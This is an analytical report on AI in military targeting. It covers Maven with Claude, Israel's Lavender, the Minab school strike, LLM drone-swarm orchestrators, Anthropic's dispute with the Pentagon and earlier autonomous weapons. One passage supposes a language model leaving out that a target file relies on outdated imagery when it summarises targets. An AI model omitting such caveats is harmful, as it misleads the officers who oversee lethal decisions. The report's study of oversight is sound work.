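Directive 3000.09 and the draft under discussion in Geneva both deal with weapons, so they mostly don't cover software that only recommends targets and leaves the selection to a person. But such software can influence which targets people attack and how quickly. Suppose the officers in a headquarters have time to consider 50 targets a day and their analysts usually find 40, so the officers can look at them all. If software supplies 500 targets in order of importance, the officers will probably look at the top 50 and never see the rest. Their superiors may also ask why they approve so few when hundreds are waiting. People would still have selected every target they attacked by the American definition, even though the choice and the pace depended on the software.

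### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven's image-recognition software marked objects such as vehicles so analysts knew where to look. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested its work on military AI. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, then became the main contractor.

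The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, puts drone and satellite pictures, radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. The version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. The software draws a yellow box around each possible target it recognises. A user can select a target, compare the distance, fuel and time for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

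The best-known evidence of Maven's speed comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. A team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. But this compares an exercise with a war, and the assessment, as CSIS quotes it, gives no rate of mistaken targets for either team.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but that figure relies on a claim by Palantir, which sells the software, that the number of users doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

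### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel was using software to propose targets in Gaza before Maven had a language model. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender reportedly marks people. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that a targeting "machine" had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. Intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 a year there. That would be an increase of more than 700 times, but it compares a day of war with a mostly peaceful year.

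Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an article that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him how the military had used Lavender after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military rejected much of their account.

| | What the officers described | What the Israeli military replied |
|---|---|---|
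| What Lavender is | AI that scores how likely a person is to be a militant | A database for cross-checking intelligence. The military says it uses no AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
| Size of the list | As many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war | Not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack |
| Time spent on each target | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was male | Analysts must examine each target independently and check it against the law |
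| Error rate | About 10 per cent | No figure |

At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take one person 206 hours, or about five working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked as militants. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of deaths.

According to the officers, the 10 per cent figure came from a manual check of whether several hundred named people belonged to Hamas or another armed group. The check did not cover whether an attack on them would be lawful or who else would be in the house. The officers said the software sometimes confused militants with police officers, civil defence workers, relatives, or people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

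The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender is. Both could be right about the human check, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Similar accounts from six insiders are better evidence than one account, but the six may have seen only part of the system, and no outside investigator has examined it.

### What the language model does in Maven

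In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude has since provided Maven's language features, but the Pentagon is replacing it because of a dispute over the limits Anthropic sets on its use.

According to CSIS, Palantir's documentation lists tools that let users ask questions about documents, build assistants for particular jobs and look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that a language model can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition software. An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains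 multiply, targeting became 50 times faster, but nobody has published measurements that would confirm this.

Press accounts differ on whether Claude chooses targets. The News' headline, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), suggests a leading role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that connects Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use, and says it does not directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

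The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) says that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It credits Maven and Claude together with speeding up the campaign, but does not say that Claude ranked the targets. These reports are compatible if older software finds and ranks the targets while Claude answers questions about them.

Even in that role, a language model could affect the choice of target. Suppose an officer asks for a summary of the ten most urgent targets in a district, and the model leaves out that one file relies on pictures from 2013. The officer would then have less reason to question that target, even though the model did not propose it.

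Nobody has said publicly what officers asked Claude during the Iran war, how often it was wrong, or whether anyone recorded its answers. A record of its answers would show whether omissions like this one occurred.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. The Washington Post put the total at 5,500 by 11 March, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put it at 13,000 after a month. That month's average was about 430 a day, less than half the number on the first day.

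Senior American officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Guardian reported that the software also used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

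The first day's total is a poor measure of what the software contributed, because the two countries had spent thousands of hours preparing target lists and the number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. More strikes did not bring a quick victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

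### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media gave death tolls of 168 and higher. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

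The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A wall went up to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth, and the school later had its own website.

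#### Causes given in press reports

Unnamed officials have told several news organisations that the target data were years out of date. One person told the Washington Post that the building was an approved target, listed as a factory. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified it as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who prepare targets never learned of this. Similarly, Patriot crews had not received the system's test results.

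More seriously, CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in military databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these accounts are right, people overrode software that had flagged the problem.

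Cuts to the staff who protect civilians may also have contributed. The Pentagon ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, as Allam (2026) describes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Wes Bryant, who had worked in an office created to protect civilians, told the Associated Press that cuts had stopped its work on updating the lists of places not to strike. His colleagues knew before the cuts that the lists were out of date, so the cuts did not create the problem but may have kept anyone from fixing it.

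O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials also blame an over-reliance on AI. This is the least specific of the reported causes, and nobody has described an output from Maven or Claude that led to the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times, but no answer has become public. A former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that AI was involved, because the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and the site was probably already on a list.

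#### Official findings

The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April, but the command kept it for further examination. *Pentagon Report* (2026), published by The Intercept, cites two officials who said the preliminary findings held the United States responsible. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, the internal inquiry blamed human error and denied that technology had caused the misidentification. Both accounts rely on leaks, and the preliminary findings could change.

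Public statements by American leaders have been less clear. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in June that he didn't think the missile was American. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces was possible. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). A nearby base could explain planners' interest in the area, but it would not make a school a lawful target.

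The fullest official conclusion comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an Antiwar.com article that quotes the mission at length. The mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the building and had been reckless in failing to find out that it was a school. Recklessness does not mean that they knew children were inside, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

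#### Palantir and Anthropic

Both companies declined to comment when the Washington Post asked them about the strike in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

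Palantir's statement is weaker than a denial, because the Pentagon has published almost no evidence of any kind. Amodei's statement is believable, since the military runs Claude on classified networks, but it means Anthropic could not tell the public whether its model had contributed to the deaths.

The strike is the deadliest known mistake in a campaign that used a language model. As far as anyone knows, people approved the building as a target and the missile flew to it, so the strike doesn't count as an accident with an autonomous weapon.

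### Whether approval means much at this speed

Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". American targets normally go through intelligence staff, a specialist who chooses suitable weapons and a lawyer before a senior commander approves them. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because it saves time on gathering data. Maven's first director, Drew Cukor, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. If so, software that halved collection time would leave analysts more than half of their time for analysis.

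Commanders can let analysts use the saved time that way, or they can demand more targets. Feldstein thinks they demanded more targets. He told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, so mistakes were inevitable. Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that Maven lets the military generate targets faster than people can check them.

Staff had more time to review a target than the 86 seconds given by dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, because they had prepared many of the targets in advance and several people can check different targets at once. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a target's file with recent satellite pictures, a team of 50 could check 1,000 targets in 20 hours. That would be a lot of work, but it was feasible in the weeks before the war, because the United States and Israel could choose when to start it.

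The people who chose the target in Minab did not have to decide within seconds, as a ship's crew under missile attack does, because the building had stood in the same place for years. Cooper's argument that AI lets American forces act before the enemy can react is much stronger for mobile missile launchers, which can drive away, than for buildings. Commanders can usually take more time over fixed targets, though they may lose some surprise.

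Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook the school for a base is too narrow, because AI can also amplify existing failures by changing how officers and lawyers make their judgements. Faster targeting means that the military acts on more of the old errors in its databases before anyone corrects them. This fits press reports about Minab, but the same error could also have killed the children in a slower campaign.

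Larry Lewis, who has advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, worries less about whether a human or a machine decides than about nobody checking the result afterwards, which he told O'Connor is the biggest risk. The response to Minab gives some support to this worry. Cohen's sources said that by early July the military had not ordered the usual in-depth review of the intelligence, although another official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

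Without such checks, nobody can work out an error rate for the campaign. Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions", according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. That is a count of investigations, not mistakes, and Cooper said that Central Command had not investigated any other allegations. The United Nations mission also blamed the United States for a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying it out.

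Central Command had few people left to look into such cases. Its team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after the Minab strike, the command tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence.

An AI program that compared target files with current maps and satellite pictures might have noticed a playground that had been visible for nine years. Lewis said that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. But such a program could encourage automation bias in the officers who used it, and they would still have to act on its warnings. CNN's sources said that commanders had overridden the warnings they had before Minab.

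## Language models in command of drones: the programmes of 2026

In Maven, a language model answers questions for officers, who then order strikes. An orchestrator gives the model a more direct part in an attack by having it turn an officer's order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. Orchestrators are attractive mainly because they could reduce the number of pilots needed. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units fly their drones one at a time and that American commanders can't spare the troops to do the same.

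### The orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon asked companies for such software on 13 January 2026 and gave them twelve days to apply. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, offered up to $100 million in prizes and expected to pay more than one winner, according to its *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit ran the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up to work on drones.

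Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that selected companies had to be ready for a first test within ten days, with harder rounds over the next six months. Companies that didn't complete a round were eliminated, and none could join later. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised immediate contracts to companies that performed well, "so we can field these capabilities at scale".

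The software has to accept orders by voice, text or touch and pass them to vehicles of any make, in the air, on land or at sea. One sample order in the guidance to companies is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which means a slanting line of five vehicles. This is close to pure translation, since a program can calculate the five positions from the shape of the formation. Another order is for the vehicles to stay put and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To obey it, the software must judge whether an approaching boat is a threat, and the order includes no instructions for what to do if it is.

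The Pentagon's competition for voice-controlled drone swarms has five phases, and the later ones include finding targets and eventually attacking them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

Officials described the human role in general terms. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the software is doing and why. This is a weaker requirement than human approval of each attack, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't require either. NextGen Defense reports that the drones must stay within constraints set by the operator. Several people familiar with the contest wanted a tighter limit. They told Bloomberg that it would be critical to confine generative AI to translating orders and to keep humans in the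 loop, according to DroneDJ (2026).

Donovan's "always" is also hard to reconcile with the guidance, which requires the orchestrator to keep working when jamming or terrain cuts the radio link. The orchestrator must also show operators which vehicles they can still reach, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This is sensible, since the officer who ordered a Patriot battery's launchers to ready in 2003 apparently did not realise that the battery would then fire by itself. But an operator who knows that the link is down still can't stop an attack.

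The day after the launch, Michael's office released a video of a related experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three explosive drones against three mock tanks. The narrator said the leader drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Auterion knows its own software, but it also has a reason to reassure people. Both descriptions could be true if the leader drone only recognised tanks that the operator had already picked, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

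Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Pentagon said the orchestrator programme had advanced and that the software let one operator direct a mixed fleet. The competition, planned for six months, had by then lasted ten. The Pentagon named no winners and said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete.

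### How an order reaches a drone

The clearest public example of such software is Fury, an orchestrator made by Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024. In February 2026 the company showed Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones, one of which blew up a truck.

TechSpot describes Fury as a system of layers. The top layer is a model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size. It reads the commander's order, draws up a plan and gives tasks to smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, which run on the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models send commands to the software that steers the wheels or keeps a drone level in the air.

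New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives "find the red vehicle" as an example of an order. The large model might send two drones to search different fields. On each drone, a smaller model would look for something red with wheels in the camera images, while the flight software kept the drone steady. If neither drone found the vehicle, the large model could send a third elsewhere. Fury can also read the technical manual of an unfamiliar vehicle and write instructions in the format the vehicle accepts, so nobody has to rewrite the vehicle's software.

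In the February demonstration, people and software divided the work as follows, according to Scout AI (2026) and TechSpot:

| Step | What a person did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Stated the objective | Interpreted it |
| Plan | Approved it before anything moved | Wrote it |
| Journey and search | Supervised | Drove to a set point, launched the drones and found the truck |
| Changes of plan | Supervised | Redirected the other vehicles and chose the next actions |
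| Explosion | Did not intervene | Cleared one drone to detonate on impact |

Scout AI says a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot says the strike happened without human intervention in real time. Both can be right, because a supervisor may watch an attack without doing anything. The commander approved the plan before a drone had found the truck, and Scout AI does not say whether anyone had to approve the later changes. If the order identified one particular truck, a person selected the target and the strike was semi-autonomous, but if it only described a kind of truck, the software selected the target.

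A commander who reads a plan carefully before approving it may notice a misunderstood order, but this review cannot catch mistakes made later. Suppose the large model interprets an order correctly 98 per cent of the time, the small model finds the right vehicle 95 per cent of the time, and the flight software hits it 99 per cent of the time. If these errors are independent, the whole sequence works about 92 per cent of the time. The most common error in this example, picking the wrong vehicle, happens after the commander has approved the plan.

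Nobody has published figures on how often Fury works. Its maker, Scout AI, staged and filmed a single mission, which shows only that the layers can work together. The company expected the software to need at least another year before it was ready for use. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Wired that the United States needs such technology to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify that the models behind it are reliable and secure.

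### What the companies were willing to build

Four well-known AI developers made different choices about the challenge. SpaceX and xAI, two Elon Musk companies that were then merging, entered together and are reportedly working on every part of the project. In 2015, Musk signed an open letter warning about the dangers of autonomous weapons.

OpenAI is taking part through a partner, Applied Intuition. According to The Decoder, OpenAI limits its contribution to functions such as voice control, and its technology will not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or select targets. That limit is harder to keep for the order about Line Bravo than for an order about formations. If OpenAI's model turns the word "threat" into a list of conditions, such as any fast boat without a transponder signal, its output helps determine what the drones will attack, even though other software checks boats against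 the list.

Google applied and got through the first selection. After an internal ethics review, it told the government on 11 February that it was leaving, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The challenge continued without Google, as Project Maven had after Google left it in 2018. A company can keep its own models out of a weapon by withdrawing, but the Pentagon can still build the weapon if another supplier is willing.

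Anthropic submitted a proposal to the drone swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon about its limits on military use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. The proposal is compatible with that refusal if a person selects every target, because an orchestrator used that way is semi-autonomous. The two would conflict in the contest's later phases if the software chose what to attack.

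### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept.

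Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it did not accept.

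The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products the Pentagon treats as a danger to Pentagon systems (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The formal letter came on 4 March. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered Claude only where customers used it directly in Pentagon contracts.

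#### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged the exclusion in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that one designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which deals with a practical problem for any armed force that depends on a commercial model. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse some military tasks. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor how the military had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael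 wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use models that remain "trapped in amber". They considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant, because the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to function. The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law applied only to deliberate sabotage, and not to a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

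The majority is right that a new version can behave differently, but this is true of every supplier's models. OpenAI and xAI also shape their models through training, so a contract that permits any lawful use doesn't guarantee that the next version will do what the last one did. In a weapon, this is also a safety problem. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after software changes, so an orchestrator built on a commercial model may need retesting whenever the supplier replaces that model.

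The courts considered whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic. They did not have to decide whether a language model can safely select targets, so neither ruling settled Amodei's original point about reliability.

The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days from 6 March, until 2 September, to remove Claude. On 25 September, the Associated Press reported that the ruling let the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that the job was unfinished (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If so, replacing a language model across a large organisation can take more than six months, even when a defense secretary orders it.

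On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the designation under the second law stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing could still end with the same result.

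### The drones to be commanded

An orchestrator is useful only to a force that owns many drones. The Pentagon's first attempt to buy them quickly was Replicator, which began under President Biden and aimed to deliver thousands of small, highly autonomous drones by August 2025. Defense One reports that it missed that target, and calls the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group essentially a rebranding of Replicator. No delivery total appears to be public, so it isn't clear by how much Replicator missed. Ukraine, by comparison, sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025.

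Through its next programme, Drone Dominance, the Pentagon buys cheap one-way attack drones after competitions called Gauntlets. The first led to orders for about 30,000 drones. After the second, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 by 2027. The orders and plans so far total about 90,000, or 45 per cent of 200,000, and two large Gauntlets remain.

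The drones seem to have improved between the two competitions. In the first, only 24 per cent of drones managed to fly 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is for individual drones and the second is for models, and a model may have needed only one good flight to pass.

In the second Gauntlet, soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models of drone, an average of about 81 per model. That is a much better test than the three attempts Ukraine allowed each maker of terminal guidance, but it can still miss rare faults. A model that goes wrong on average once in 100 flights has a 44 per cent chance of completing 81 flights without a fault. The published results cover drones flying and attacking under operators, and do not show how they would behave under an orchestrator's orders.

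On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone projects together under a four-star officer. Max Strasiser, chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, also speaks for the orchestrator programme. A memo of 30 November, described by Vincent, calls for the command to start work by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

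Congress must authorise such a command, and the memo gives officials until the end of December to discuss the powers they want. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. A delay in Congress might therefore not delay all of the command's work.

The drones, the software and the headquarters could all be ready in 2027, though the Pentagon can miss its own deadlines, as it did with Replicator. Their schedules don't depend on evidence that the software works, and a headquarters with 200,000 drones and too few pilots would be under pressure to use whatever orchestrator it had.

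### Demonstrated, bought and used in combat

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that any armed force had used a language model to direct drones in an attack on an enemy. These programmes had reached very different stages:

| Programme | Furthest stage publicly known | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator challenge | Companies have built and shown prototypes | Interprets orders, and in some entries may do more |
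| Scout AI's Fury | One live demonstration with explosives | Plans the mission and directs the vehicles |
| Swarm Forge | An experiment against mock tanks | None known |
| Drone Dominance | About 30,000 drones ordered | None known |
| Claude in Maven | Used in the war with Iran | Answers questions and summarises information |
| Swarmer's software in Ukraine | Used in combat, usually with three drones | None known |

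An order for drones doesn't show how many have reached combat units. Scout AI has four contracts with the Pentagon, but they don't prove that the armed forces have bought Fury for use in the field.

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer is probably the closest comparison from an actual war. An operator marks a zone to search for enemy positions, and the software coordinates the drones. A typical group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers has a crew of three, so the software doesn't yet reduce the number of pilots needed. Swarmer designed it to manage up to 690 drones and has tested it successfully with 25. The typical group is far smaller than the design limit, which supports the judgement in TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* that true military swarming is still largely unproven in combat.

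Less is known about China. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that could drive itself on support missions and reportedly used AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. Support is a more limited role than commanding an attack, and a product launch is weak evidence that an army has adopted the vehicle. But the launch does suggest that Chinese companies are also connecting language models to military vehicles, which gives American officials some basis for citing competition with China.

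## How often and how fast such weapons entered service, and how they failed

The 2026 programmes that put language models in command of drones have almost no record, but the record of older autonomous weapons is long enough to show how many projects reached service, how long they took and how soon the weapons killed the wrong people. Several researchers have listed such weapons, though none set out to answer these questions.

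### What the existing lists cover

Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled the largest list of such systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By April 2017 it included 381 military systems, mostly from twelve big arms-producing countries. A system qualified if it could perform a function by itself in any of five areas, such as moving around or detecting its own faults. The list therefore included unarmed systems, which made up 195 of the entries. The researchers left out guided munitions, including missiles and torpedoes, because they would have needed a separate study.

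Only 154 of the 381 systems used autonomy for any part of targeting. In 50 of them, software helped to find targets but a person decided whether to attack. Another 24 only collected information for other weapons or for commanders. For 31, mostly air defences, public sources did not show whether the system could attack by itself. The remaining 49, or 28 per cent of the 175 systems known to be armed, could attack without an operator's direct involvement. If all 31 unclear systems could too, the share would be 46 per cent. The figure of 49 is probably too low, because the study describes an automatic mode for Aegis but leaves it out of the appendix that names these weapons.

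The Future of Life Institute describes a second dataset, in which the researcher Heather Roff recorded whether each of 284 weapon systems had any of about 20 abilities, such as navigation, homing and firing. The systems came from the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany, the five largest arms exporters. The institute funded the study, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*. Neither account gives the number of weapons that could attack without approval. Roff included only weapons already deployed, so the dataset can't show what share of projects succeed.

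Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 countries have operated. The systems date from the 1970s onwards and include short-range guns and missiles, longer-range defences and defences against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts deliberately included types that had shot down airliners, so an accident rate based on their catalogue would be too high. Air defences generally have both a manual and an automatic mode, but Bode and Watts do not say how many can fire without approval. Their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) covers 24 loitering munitions and warns that a weapon may have autonomous features that no armed force has used.

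These lists disagree partly because no accepted test exists for whether a weapon is fully autonomous (*Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). SIPRI found automatic or semi-automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. Scharre and Horowitz had earlier counted only operator-supervised weapons and found them in at least 30. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reported no known up-to-date review that covered land, air and sea together.

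### From first test to first rule

The table gives dates for nine weapons from the earlier cases. A wrongful killing here means the death of someone the weapon's users did not intend to kill or had no right to kill. A specific rule means a treaty, policy or order that limited the weapon's attacks and applied to the people using it.

| Weapon | First test | In service | First known wrongful killing | First specific rule |
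|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored sea mine | Not known | 1877 | 1905 | 1907 |
| Mk 24 homing torpedo | 1942 | 1943 | None known | 1943 |
| Phalanx | 1973 | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Not known | 1982 | None known | None known |
| Aegis | 1974 | 1983 | 1988 | 2012 |
| Patriot | Not known | 1984 | 2003 | 1984 |
| Harpy | Not known | By 1994 | None known | None known |
| Super aEgis II sentry gun | Not known | 2010 | None known | None known |
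| Molniya drone with onboard targeting | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | None known |

Some of these dates are debatable. The date for the mine is when Germany's C 77 entered service, though other navies had mines earlier. The 1905 deaths are the earliest clearly dated ones in the American list of ships sunk by drifting mines. The sentry gun's date, 2010, is the year its development ended. The date for a killing by Aegis is the shooting down of Iran Air 655, although a captain decided to fire. The Molniya's first tests were attacks on a Ukrainian city, according to Ukrainian officials.

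Phalanx, Aegis and the Mk 24 took a median of seven years to go from first test to service. The Mk 24, the only one of the three developed in wartime, took one year. For the five weapons with a known wrongful killing, the first came a median of nine years after the weapon entered service. If the four weapons with no known wrongful killing would each take longer than any of those five, the median for all nine is 28 years. But one of the four, the anti-ship Tomahawk, was in service for only about twelve years, and nobody is known to have fired one in combat, so its clean record is little evidence that it was safe.

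The median time from entering service to the first specific rule was 29 years, but there was no typical wait. Patriot and the Mk 24 torpedo had limits from the start, because armed forces wanted to protect their own people. Aircrews did not drop the Mk 24 when working with friendly ships, and the Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. Mines, Phalanx and Aegis went about 30 years before a treaty or a general policy covered them.

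New rules did not always follow soon after a wrongful killing. Governments agreed on rules for mines two years after the 1905 deaths, and the Air Force restricted Patriot soon after it killed an American pilot. But the American directive on autonomy came 23 years after the first death from Phalanx and 24 years after Iran Air 655. By then the navy had changed the displays and training on Aegis ships, which may have improved safety more than the directive did.

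### What share of projects reached service

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually mention Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy. All four entered service, but they are well known because they did, so they are poor evidence of how often such weapons enter service.

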